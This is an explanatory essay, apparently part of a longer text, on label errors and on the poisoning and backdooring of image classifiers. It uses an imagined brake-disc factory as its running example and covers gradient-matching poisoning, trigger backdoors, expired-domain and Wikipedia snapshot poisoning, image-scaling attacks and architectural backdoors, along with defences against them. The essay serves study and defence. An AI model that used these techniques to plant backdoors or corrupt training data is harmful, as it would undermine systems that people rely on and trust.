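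Many labelling errors begin where one organisation hands work to another. A university researcher told the interviewers that carmakers may not share their requirements directly with suppliers, so the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. A machine-learning expert at a safety-software company reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the labels were for. One project used a list of classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. More instructions don't always help, and an expert at an annotation company complained of 140-page guidelines.

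The same problem could arise at the disc factory. Its brake engineers want every crack labelled, but the instruction that reaches an outside labelling company might say only "mark visible damage". Annotators could follow that instruction carefully and still label discs with hairline cracks as sound. Because they would agree with one another, checking their labels for consistency would not reveal the mistake.

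Interviews like these are good evidence of how errors arise but not of how common they are. The researchers also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, which may have removed some that are rare but dangerous. Some of the 18 types, such as the missing feedback loop, are better described as causes of wrong labels than as kinds of wrong label.

### How many test labels are wrong

Public test sets give an idea of how common wrong labels are, because other researchers can check them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates the share of wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. The estimates average at least 3.3%, and range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

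Crowd workers confirmed label errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers commonly use as a test set. This is a minimum, since the workers checked only the photographs that an algorithm had flagged. Experts reviewed a sample of the remaining photographs and found problems in 16%, which brought the estimate for the whole set close to 20%.

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs from scratch, with suggestions from several models to consult. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Much of the gap between 12% and 20% comes from photographs that show two classes but have a label naming only one. Northcutt and colleagues counted these as problems, and leaving them out reduces their estimate to roughly 10%. Volkov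 and colleagues treat such labels as incomplete rather than wrong, and found more than one class in a third of all photographs.

They blame the errors largely on minimally trained crowd workers, classes with overlapping definitions, and the rule of one label per photograph. The label was typically the search term used to find the photograph.

Wrong labels are much more common among the photographs that classifiers fail on. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Excluding photographs the annotators were unsure about, 61% of these had a wrong label according to the new labels. By an older relabelling, the figure is 69%. Only 11% were correctly labelled, showed a single kind of object, and contained nothing that any classifier named.

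This is a problem for developers who build harder test sets by keeping the pictures that existing classifiers get wrong. Guo found that in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Careful selection can avoid the problem. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures from those a classifier had got wrong, and Guo's one human annotator judged about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Guo has not yet released the code and data for these results.

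### What wrong test labels do to scores and rankings

Correcting the labels changes the scores of some models much more than others. When Volkov and colleagues counted any class present in a photograph as a right answer, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, an image classifier trained with ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%.

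Part of EVA-02's lead on the old labels probably came from learning ImageNet's labelling patterns. On photographs with a single class and a correct original label, EVA-02 scored 97% and GPT-5.4 scored 81%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the right answer for 36% of the photographs and GPT-5.4 for 46%.

Northcutt and colleagues had noticed something similar when they compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large network, came first on the old labels and 29th on the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some of this reversal may be due to how they chose the photographs. They used only those where reviewers agreed with the label predicted by ResNet-50, a network closely related to ResNet-18. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

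Later studies also found fairly stable rankings. On the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, Guo's corrections moved the ten best models by at most two places. The best model's score rose by 8 points when the correct classes were added to the accepted answers, but by only 1 point when they replaced the old ones, because the model then lost credit for agreeing with wrong labels.

Stable rankings partly reassure a researcher who wants to know which of two models is better, but the disc factory needs to know the miss rate itself, and a few wrong labels can distort that measurement badly. Suppose a test set of 10,000 discs has 100 cracked ones, and the inspectors wrongly label just 0.1% of the sound discs as cracked. The set then has 110 discs labelled "cracked", including 10 sound ones. A perfect classifier passes those 10, so its measured miss rate is 9%.

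With the March inspector's labels in the test set, a classifier that passes every disc with a hairline crack and makes no other mistakes has a measured miss rate of zero, though its true rate is 30%. A classifier that catches these cracks appears to reject 30 sound discs, so engineers who trust the test will install the worse classifier.

### Finding wrong labels by disagreement

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so engineers often start with the labels that differ from a trained classifier's predictions. Northcutt and colleagues did this with a method called confident learning. In the disc factory, the engineers would split the photographs into parts and score each part with a network trained on the others. The method uses these scores to estimate how many labels are wrong, then ranks the photographs by margin, which is the score for the recorded class minus the highest score for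 any other class. A disc labelled "sound" that scores 0.08 for "sound" and 0.92 for "cracked" has a margin of −0.84. If the method estimates 50 wrong labels, reviewers check the 50 photographs with the lowest margins.

Across the ten test sets, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. Many of the rest were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit. A low margin means the label is surprising given the other examples, and a correct label on a rare object is surprising too. The network would probably miss the shattering crack that occurs once in 50,000 discs, so the correct label, "cracked", would go near the top of the list. Engineers who deleted flagged photographs without looking at them could lose their only example of the most dangerous defect.

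The method can also miss systematic errors. If the inspectors label every hairline crack as sound, the network learns to do the same, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

Automatic methods for finding label errors have done poorly on real errors, at least in data for programs that locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people carefully recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors these people found. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to four data sets and found that methods that do well on artificial errors do poorly on real ones. Most of the real errors were objects that nobody had labelled, many of them small or partly hidden. If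 the disc factory asked annotators to outline each crack, overlooked cracks would probably be a bigger concern than misnamed ones.

### Asking more people, or testing the disc

Having several inspectors label each disc is a good defence against slips. If three inspectors each make independent errors on 20% of discs, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. But if all three believe that hairline cracks are scratches, the majority is wrong about every hairline crack.

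For ambiguous photographs, the engineers can keep the disagreement instead of voting it away. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each object and recorded the split as a "soft label". If 4 of 11 inspectors call a disc cracked, the loss becomes

−(4/11) ln(score for "cracked") − (7/11) ln(score for "sound")

which is lowest when the network gives "cracked" a score of 4/11, or 0.36. This is the share of inspectors who see a crack, which need not equal the probability that there is one.

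The inspectors should give their answers before they see anyone else's. In a 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that people who were shown the class an earlier annotator had proposed for each object tended to confirm it on some data sets. They also warn that careless relabelling can introduce more errors than it removes.

None of this would have exposed the labels from March if the other inspectors shared the same mistaken belief. To find such errors, the factory needs a test that does not rely on judging photographs, such as ultrasound, and has to include discs that every inspector called sound. About three in every thousand of those discs would have a hairline crack.

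## How can an attacker corrupt the training data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a classifier learns. An attacker could bribe an inspector to label cracked discs as sound, though an ultrasonic test would expose this too. Other attacks are subtler, and some leave every label correct. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks into three kinds by the attacker's aim.

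| Aim | Effect on the finished classifier | What the attacker must do later | In the disc factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | More errors on ordinary inputs | Nothing | The classifier becomes so unreliable that the factory switches it off |
| One chosen input (targeted poisoning) | A wrong answer on that input | Nothing | One particular cracked disc passes |
| Backdoor | A wrong answer on any input with the trigger | Put the trigger on the input | Any cracked disc with a dot of yellow paint passes |

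General damage is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers the accuracy that engineers already monitor. The other two kinds can leave that accuracy almost unchanged.

The NIST catalogue also describes attacks on a group of similar inputs. The inspector who labelled every hairline crack as sound in March would have carried out one if he had done it on purpose. He needed only 30 wrong labels in 10,000, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the size of the group, not the whole collection.

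### Attacks that change labels and attacks that don't

An attacker who controls labels can flip some of them. Random flips are inefficient, but a few carefully chosen ones can have a large effect. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied classifiers that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, like a single artificial neuron. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a "0" that such a classifier could classify as a "4" if an attacker changed just two training labels.

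That digit is an extreme case. The lowest average for any of the study's 15 data sets was about 3% of the labels. The count is the smallest number of label changes that lets some linear classifier fit all the labels and give the attacker's answer, but training may produce a different classifier. Gupta and colleagues proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large data set. A factory can estimate how few labels an attacker would need to change, but usually can't calculate it exactly.

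In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct. This suits an attacker who can supply examples but not label them. For instance, malware writers can submit files to services that collect malware, but antivirus programs assign the labels.

### Choosing poison for one disc

Suppose the attacker wants one particular cracked disc to pass. The task is to find a set of poisoned photographs P that solves this problem:

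choose P to minimise L(x, "sound"; w*)

where w* minimises the average of L over C and P together

Here x is the photograph of the cracked disc, and C is the set of untouched training photographs. L(x, "sound"; w) is the loss of a network with weights w if the label of x were "sound". This loss is small when the network gives "sound" a high score, so the first line is the attacker's goal. The second line is the factory's ordinary training, which turns the photographs into weights w*. The attacker controls P but not w*. To avoid being noticed, the attacker must also limit the number of poisoned photographs and the change to each pixel. An attacker who wants to cause general damage solves a similar nested problem, but tries to raise the loss over many clean photographs.

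Choosing P is difficult because w* depends on it through the whole of training. To test one version of P, the attacker has to train a network on it, and there are far too many possible versions to try them all.

In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a shortcut called gradient matching. The attacker calculates the slopes that training would use if the collection included x labelled "sound". The attacker then makes tiny changes to photographs of sound discs until training on them produces similar slopes.

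A network with only two weights shows the effect. Let the slopes of the attacker's loss be 0.6 and −0.8. An unaltered photograph of a sound disc has slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, and after the alteration they are 0.7 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one training step on that photograph changes the attacker's loss by about

unaltered: −0.1 × (0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × 0.6) = 0

altered: −0.1 × (0.6 × 0.7 + (−0.8) × (−0.5)) = −0.082

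Over many training steps, the many altered photographs move the weights roughly as if the factory had trained on the photograph of the cracked disc with the label "sound". That photograph is not in the collection, though, and every label is correct.

### Planting a trigger

According to the NIST catalogue, the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The network learnt to associate the patch with that class. Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer, but the same attack works for anyone who controls some of the training images and their labels.

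The trigger is a shortcut, like the blue mat, except that someone has put it there on purpose. Take a cracked disc with a yellow dot and the label "sound". The crack is obvious, so the network gives "sound" a score of only 0.05. If the dot sends a signal of 0.8 into the "sound" total, the slope for its weight is

(0.05 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.76

This is steep, so the weight grows quickly. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker paints dots on discs that really are sound. Such a disc may already score 0.95 for "sound", and the slope is then

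(0.95 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.04

That is 19 times smaller, because the network can already predict the label without the dot. This is consistent with NIST's observation that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. Clean-label backdoors are also the more realistic threat, since a worker with a paintbrush could plant one without tampering with the image store or the labels.

A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, or an ordinary object. One team poisoned face-recognition systems with triggers such as sunglasses and earrings, which an attacker can wear in front of a camera. Testing the classifier on held-out photographs without the trigger will not reveal any of these backdoors.

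### Sixty dollars for 40,000 pictures

Researchers studying poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would do this in practice.

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image collections publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves. Each user downloads the pictures separately, and may get different pictures from the ones the maintainers saw. Website owners rent their domain names, so when an owner stops paying, an attacker can take over the name and serve a different picture from the same address.

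Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. Even a new collection can have this weakness. The maintainers of another collection, COYO-700M, spent nearly a year gathering it, so some of the domains hosting its pictures had expired by the day it came out. On that day, $1,000 would have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of its pictures.

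The team bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded who asked for the pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures, so they did no harm.

An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To test whether an attack can work despite this, the team poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a network that matches pictures with text. They replaced 1,000 pictures hosted on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. This made the network assign a chosen picture to the wrong class in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the poisoning made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

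Another route works for text. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism quickly, but many training sets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article said when the copying program reached it. The program takes the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can estimate the moment:

time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)

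These estimates were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. Since roughly a third of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They calculated this from past edits, without editing any articles. Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would make the real figure lower.

An attacker cannot use either route against a factory that photographs its own discs, but could still corrupt the data through the image store, the outside labelling company or the factory's own staff. The factory would become exposed to either route if it added pictures from the web, or started from a network that someone else had trained on such pictures.

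### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different pictures. They found one in CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, and the domain's new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

This is only moderately reassuring. In CC3M, the team checked only domains with more than ten pictures, so an attacker who bought many small domains could have escaped notice. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed picture, and the team examined a few thousand of them. The search also ended in 2022 or 2023, when few people outside research knew of the method.

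Attackers have poisoned other systems. The NIST catalogue, from March 2025, gives three examples:

- Users of Twitter taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.
- Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that family.

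Cinà and colleagues add the case of a group of extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens with an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search. All of these attackers sent bad examples to systems that took in material from the public, and none needed to solve a nested optimisation problem. In NIST's three cases, the systems kept learning after release. These cases show that poisoning is a real threat, but they are poor evidence about the more sophisticated attacks on image classifiers, for which nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories.

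### How often targeted poisoning works

The average success rates that researchers usually report hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, applied gradient matching to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took 100 test pictures of aeroplanes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks. They tried every attack on eight networks, poisoning 1% of the training set (500 of 50,000 pictures) each time.

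The average success rate was 78.94%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

To find out which pictures are hard to attack, the team trained 100 networks on clean data and counted how often they classified each test picture correctly during training. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 pictures the networks most often got right, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they least often got right. If this holds for discs, an attacker could more easily get a doubtful hairline crack accepted than a wide one. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training pictures in each. There, the pictures the networks least often got right were sometimes the hardest to poison.

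Some of these successes may not be due to the poison. When the team compared target classes in more detail, they discarded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and class because the clean network already gave the answer the attacker wanted. The success rate for the pictures with the fewest right answers is the most likely to be inflated this way.

In these attacks, the attacker was also assumed to know the clean training data, the network's design, the training method and the exact picture to be misclassified. Attackers who have to practise on a substitute network do much worse, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In the factory, the attacker would need to know in advance how one disc will look to the camera, including its position, the lighting and the dust on it. An attack built for one picture is not expected to work on others, even of the same class. An attacker who wanted to get cracked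 discs past the camera regularly would probably choose a backdoor, because a dot of paint works on any disc.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

If a factory collects ten times as many photographs, an attacker who needs to corrupt a fixed share of them must corrupt ten times as many, but the extra photographs give no protection against an attack that needs only a fixed number.

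For language models, the answer seems to depend on the attacker's aim. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, cite an argument by Souly and colleagues (2025) that a successful attack may need only a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the training set. Halder and colleagues themselves studied general damage, and there the share matters. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

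damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Damage here means the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The values of C and a varied with model size and training length.

A plausible reason for the difference is that training uses each photograph once per pass through the data, whether the collection holds 10,000 or a million. Fifty photographs of cracked discs with yellow dots and the label "sound" therefore push the dot's weight by about the same total amount in either case, and clean photographs without dots do little to reverse it. An attacker who wants general damage has to outweigh the clean photographs, which all push the classifier towards the right answers. Targeted poisoning probably lies in between, because correctly labelled photographs of discs that resemble the target counteract the poisoned ones.

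Results for image classifiers are consistent with this but don't prove it. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, only 0.00025% of their collection, whereas Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of theirs. When Xu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.1%, or 50 pictures, attacks on pictures of dogs still succeeded 66% of the time for the pictures classified correctly least often and 26% for those classified correctly most often. But the two experiments used different networks, tasks and attacks. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed and vary only the number of clean ones. Until someone runs that test on a classifier like the factory's, its engineers shouldn't count on a bigger collection to protect them.

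### Checking that the pictures have not changed

The simplest defence against a swapped picture is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the user's download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

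After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten collections, six collections, including LAION-400M, began to provide hashes of their images. The team also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download program. But three large collections released after the team first published its findings had no such hashes.

Hashes also reject many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites often resize and recompress their pictures, so a strict check would reject about 62% of the pictures still online. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

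For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

The disc factory can use hashes more easily, because it has no reason to alter its original photographs. The camera could calculate a hash as it takes each picture, and the inspector's computer could calculate another that covers the picture, the label and the inspector's name. The factory would have to keep the hashes where someone with access to the image store couldn't replace them. The engineers could then detect any later change to a picture or label. But a hash only shows whether a file has changed. If a worker paints a dot on the disc before the photograph, or a bribed inspector enters the wrong label,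 the hash will still match even though the data is poisoned. The inspector's name does help the engineers find his other labels once they suspect him.

### Filtering out odd examples

If engineers can't trust the source, they can look for examples that don't fit. In one method, called spectral signatures, they run all the photographs labelled "sound" through a trained network and record the outputs of one of its last layers. They find the direction in which these outputs vary most, remove the photographs that lie farthest out along it, and train again.

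This works if the trigger causes more variation than anything else. Suppose the dot shifts a photograph by a distance d along some direction, and a share s of the photographs have it. The dot then adds a variance of

s(1 − s)d²

With d = 10 and s = 5%, this is 4.75. If the photographs already have a variance of 1 in that direction, the total is 5.75. Suppose the largest natural difference, between black and silver coatings, has a variance of 3. The total for the dot is larger, so the filter removes the right photographs. With s = 0.5%, the total is only about 1.5, so the filter separates the photographs by coating instead and removes those of sound discs with an unusual finish. The filter can therefore worsen the gaps in the data while leaving the poison in place.

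The NIST catalogue describes the same trade-off, in which filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. It also cites experiments in which spectral signatures and a related method failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

Without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A yellow dot that predicts "sound" could be an attacker's trigger or a mark that a careful worker puts on discs after an extra check. To tell them apart, someone has to ask why the dots are there.

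Other defences examine the trained network. Trigger reconstruction, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes the network put almost any disc into one class. If adding a few yellow pixels makes the network classify every cracked disc as sound, the engineers have probably found a backdoor. Trigger reconstruction generally assumes that the pattern is small and fixed, so it may miss a trigger that spreads across the picture or changes from one picture to the next.

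### Training in separate parts and taking a vote

A different approach is to limit the effect of any poison that gets in. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed dividing the training data into non-overlapping parts, training a separate network on each, and combining their outputs by vote. A poisoned photograph can affect only the network trained on the part that contains it.

Suppose the factory trains 50 networks, and for a certain disc 35 vote "cracked" and 15 vote "sound". In the worst case, each part that the attacker corrupts turns one "cracked" vote into a "sound" vote, which narrows the lead of 20 by two. The vote is 26 to 24 after nine corrupted parts and 25 to 25 after ten. The answer therefore stays "cracked" with up to ten corrupted parts if the factory treats a tie as "cracked", and with up to nine if it treats a tie as "sound". This proof, called a certificate, holds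 for any kind of poison, including kinds not yet invented.

The proof holds only if the rule that assigns a photograph to a part does not depend on the other photographs. Otherwise, one extra photograph could reshuffle all the parts. If the rule uses the photograph's content, replacing one photograph with another can affect two parts, the one that loses the old photograph and the one that gains the new one. The certificate guarantees only that the poison has not changed the answer. If honest inspectors have mislabelled hairline cracks in every part, the networks will give the same wrong answer.

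Networks trained on only part of the data will usually make more mistakes than one trained on all of it, though how many more depends on the task. If the factory has 50,000 photographs and 1% of them show cracked discs, each of the 50 networks learns from 1,000 photographs with about ten cracked discs, of which perhaps three have hairline cracks. With ten parts instead of 50, each network would learn from about 50 cracked discs, but even a unanimous vote would withstand changes to only four or five parts.

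Voting reduces accuracy most on rare defects, because it limits the influence of any small group of examples, poisoned or not. If the factory has a single photograph of the shattering crack, only one of the 50 networks was trained on it, and the other 49 can outvote that network.

The guarantee also covers few poisoned pictures compared with the number used in laboratory attacks. Xu and colleagues poisoned 500 of 50,000 pictures. If those were spread evenly over 50 parts, every part would contain ten, and the certificate would guarantee nothing, though the attack might still fail. Voting is most useful if the factory already controls its data well and wants protection against the few bad photographs that get through. The factory can also send discs with a close vote to the ultrasonic test.

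## What does a classifier inherit from its architecture, pre-trained parts and software?

Even with perfect photographs and labels, the disc factory depends on other people's work. Its engineers choose a published network design and usually start from weights that someone else trained. They also rely on outside software to resize the pictures, train the network and convert it to run on the production line's computer. Any of these can contain a mistake or a planted fault that no check of the training data would find.

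### A classifier that cannot answer "neither"

The design of the last layer limits the possible answers. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the known classes, so the disc classifier has to choose between "cracked" and "sound" even if the picture shows something else. Suppose a worker leaves a glove on the line. It looks like neither kind of disc, so both of the last layer's numbers are low, say −6 for "cracked" and −5 for "sound". The scores are

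cracked: e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−5) ≈ 0.27

sound: e^−5 / (e^−6 + e^−5) ≈ 0.73

A disc with the numbers 1 and 2 gets the same scores, because softmax depends only on the difference between the numbers, not on whether both are low. With −9 and −5, the glove would score 0.98 for "sound". A failed lamp is more dangerous than a glove, because the classifier may label every black picture "sound" and pass all the discs.

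The engineers could add a third class, "something else", but the network would learn it from examples, so it might recognise gloves and rags and still pass a spanner. They could also score each class separately with 1/(1 + e^−z). The disc then gets 0.73 and 0.88, while the glove gets 0.002 and 0.007, and the factory can stop the line when both scores are low. But training doesn't force an unfamiliar object to produce low scores, so the factory also needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

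### A crack narrower than a pixel

Cameras usually take larger pictures than a network accepts, so software shrinks them first. Suppose a camera photographs a metal disc 320 mm across at 4,000 × 4,000 pixels, so each pixel covers 0.08 mm. A hairline crack in the disc is one pixel wide and 60 brightness levels darker than the metal, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network accepts 200 × 200 pixels, so each block of 20 × 20 pixels becomes one pixel.

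If the software averages each block, a crack running straight down a block fills one column in 20 and darkens the average by only 60/20, or 3 levels, which camera noise and the grain of the metal can easily hide. If the software keeps a single pixel from each block, that pixel has only a one in 20 chance of lying on the crack. An inspector who looks at the full-size photograph will correctly label the disc "cracked", but the reduced image given to the network may not show the crack.

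More training cannot restore what the software removed. The engineers could instead cut the photograph into 400 tiles and classify each at full resolution. This takes about 400 times as much computing, and a false alarm in any tile rejects the whole disc. To wrongly reject no more than 2% of sound discs, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only about one tile in 20,000, if the errors are independent.

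### A picture that changes when it shrinks

An attacker can exploit the same step. If the software keeps one pixel from each block, 40,000 of the 16 million pixels determine everything the network receives. By changing only that 0.25%, an attacker can make a picture that looks like a cracked disc at full size but like a sound one once shrunk. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for success: the altered picture must be indistinguishable from the original, and its shrunken version must be close to the picture the attacker wants.

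According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the network. The attack can deceive a finished classifier or hide a backdoor trigger in its training data. In the second case, an inspector checking the stored photographs would find ordinary discs with correct labels, while the network trained on discs with yellow dots. But the attacker has to edit the digital file, so a worker with only a paintbrush could not do this.

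Averaging every pixel in a block is a good defence. To change the average by 60 levels, the attacker would have to change the block's 400 pixels by an average of 60, which people would notice. Erwin Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent these attacks, including one that reconstructs the picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) objects that the proposals are incompatible with existing scaling methods or reduce picture quality, and proposes detecting the attack instead. One detection method shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. Incompatibility is less of a problem for a factory that controls its own software and can train the network on pictures shrunk by the safer method.

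### Backdoors in the network's design

A network's architecture consists of its operations and the connections between them. Training changes the weights, but some operations, such as replacing a negative total with zero, have no weights and stay as the designer wrote them. An attacker can hide a backdoor in these fixed operations without altering the training data, and the backdoor remains even if the developer discards every weight and retrains the network on their own data.

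Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection that runs from the picture straight to a late layer and carries a detector for a small checkerboard. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each region of 3 × 3 pixels, the detector calculates two numbers and multiplies them:

w = average of (e^x − 1)^10

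b = average of (e^−x − 1)^10

The values 1 and 10 come from a simpler version of the detector. A white pixel contributes 224 to the average w and 0.01 to the average b, and a black pixel does the reverse. A checkerboard makes both averages large, so their product is about 12,000, while solid white gives a product of about 2. The network adds this product to its internal signals, and the checkerboard's is large enough to overwhelm them.

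On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 80.2% without the checkerboard and 10.0% with it, no better than guessing. The team then discarded the weights and retrained the same kind of backdoored design from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. Retraining removed two backdoors that other methods had stored in the weights, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. In the examples shown, the network classified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. However, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, and the design worked only for a checkerboard.

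Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both limits by building logic gates out of ordinary network arithmetic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

NOT a = 1 − a

a NAND b = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

where sign turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. The second gate gives 0 only when a and b are both 1. Any logical rule can be built from NAND gates, so an attacker could write "if these pixels are yellow, answer 'sound'" without using a single weight.

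Researchers built 12 types of backdoor, half of which needed nine lines of code or fewer. In their tests, each backdoor worked on every picture with the trigger and did not reduce accuracy on the others. When they trained a backdoored network and a clean one from the same random starting point, the two ended up with identical weights, so examining the weights could not have revealed the backdoor.

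These tests added the trigger to digital pictures. A painted dot would look slightly different on each disc, so the backdoor would have to tolerate that variation, making accidental activation more likely. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a later backdoor with a different aim, which is to leak information between users whose requests a computer processes together. Such a leak would matter more to a shared hospital service than to a factory with one camera.

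### What an inspector could find

Langford and colleagues asked 11 students and researchers to look for backdoors in neural network code. The participants knew that the code might contain one and had two minutes for each design. When there was a backdoor, they found it 37% of the time. They also suspected many harmless lines, most often a standard command that downloads ready-made weights. The study is too small for a precise estimate, and a professional reviewer would have more time, but the results suggest that a quick look at the code is a poor defence.

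A reviewer can search for backdoors more systematically by following the data. A backdoor that survives retraining needs a signal whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw picture, the final scores or the output of a layer with frozen weights. The reviewer can therefore check the few places where the network uses such signals for a path that bypasses the trainable layers. A diagram of the compiled network shows these paths best. Some drawing tools show only the parts that have weights and would miss most of these backdoors. Harmless networks can also have tangled paths that look suspicious.

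Langford and colleagues also tried placing a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. These layers distorted the trigger and disrupted the backdoors while reducing accuracy only slightly, though they describe the protection as partial. According to the 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, there is little basis for comparing automatic detectors because no mainstream benchmark labels structural backdoors in detail. For the disc factory, the safest choice is probably a simple, well-known design from its original publisher.

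### Why a pre-trained model keeps its faults

A pre-trained model is one that someone has already trained, usually on a large general collection. In fine-tuning, the engineers replace its last layer with one for "cracked" and "sound" and continue training on their own photographs. Fine-tuning needs far fewer photographs than starting from random weights, but some of the old weights hardly change.

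Fine-tuning can leave associations from earlier training in place because training changes each weight in proportion to the signal it carries. If a feature never appears in the factory's photographs, its signal is zero and the weight stays the same. For example, suppose the earlier training taught the network to treat blue backgrounds as a sign of damage. If none of the factory's photographs has a blue background, fine-tuning does little to remove this association.

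Experiments support this. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tend to survive fine-tuning even when the new data do not contain them. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that networks inherit biases, but corrected them with fairly small changes to the new data, often with almost no loss of performance. The two results are consistent if the new data must contradict the old bias, not merely lack it. The factory would then need to include some sound discs on a blue background in its new data. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) found that models first trained on labelled collections such as ImageNet-21k were more likely to keep their biases than models first trained on pictures without labels.

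Building a classifier on a public pre-trained model also makes it easier to deceive, because attackers can download most of the weights it started from. In more than 20,000 comparisons, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that attacks prepared with only the public weights were nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the fine-tuned model.

### Can fine-tuning remove a planted backdoor?

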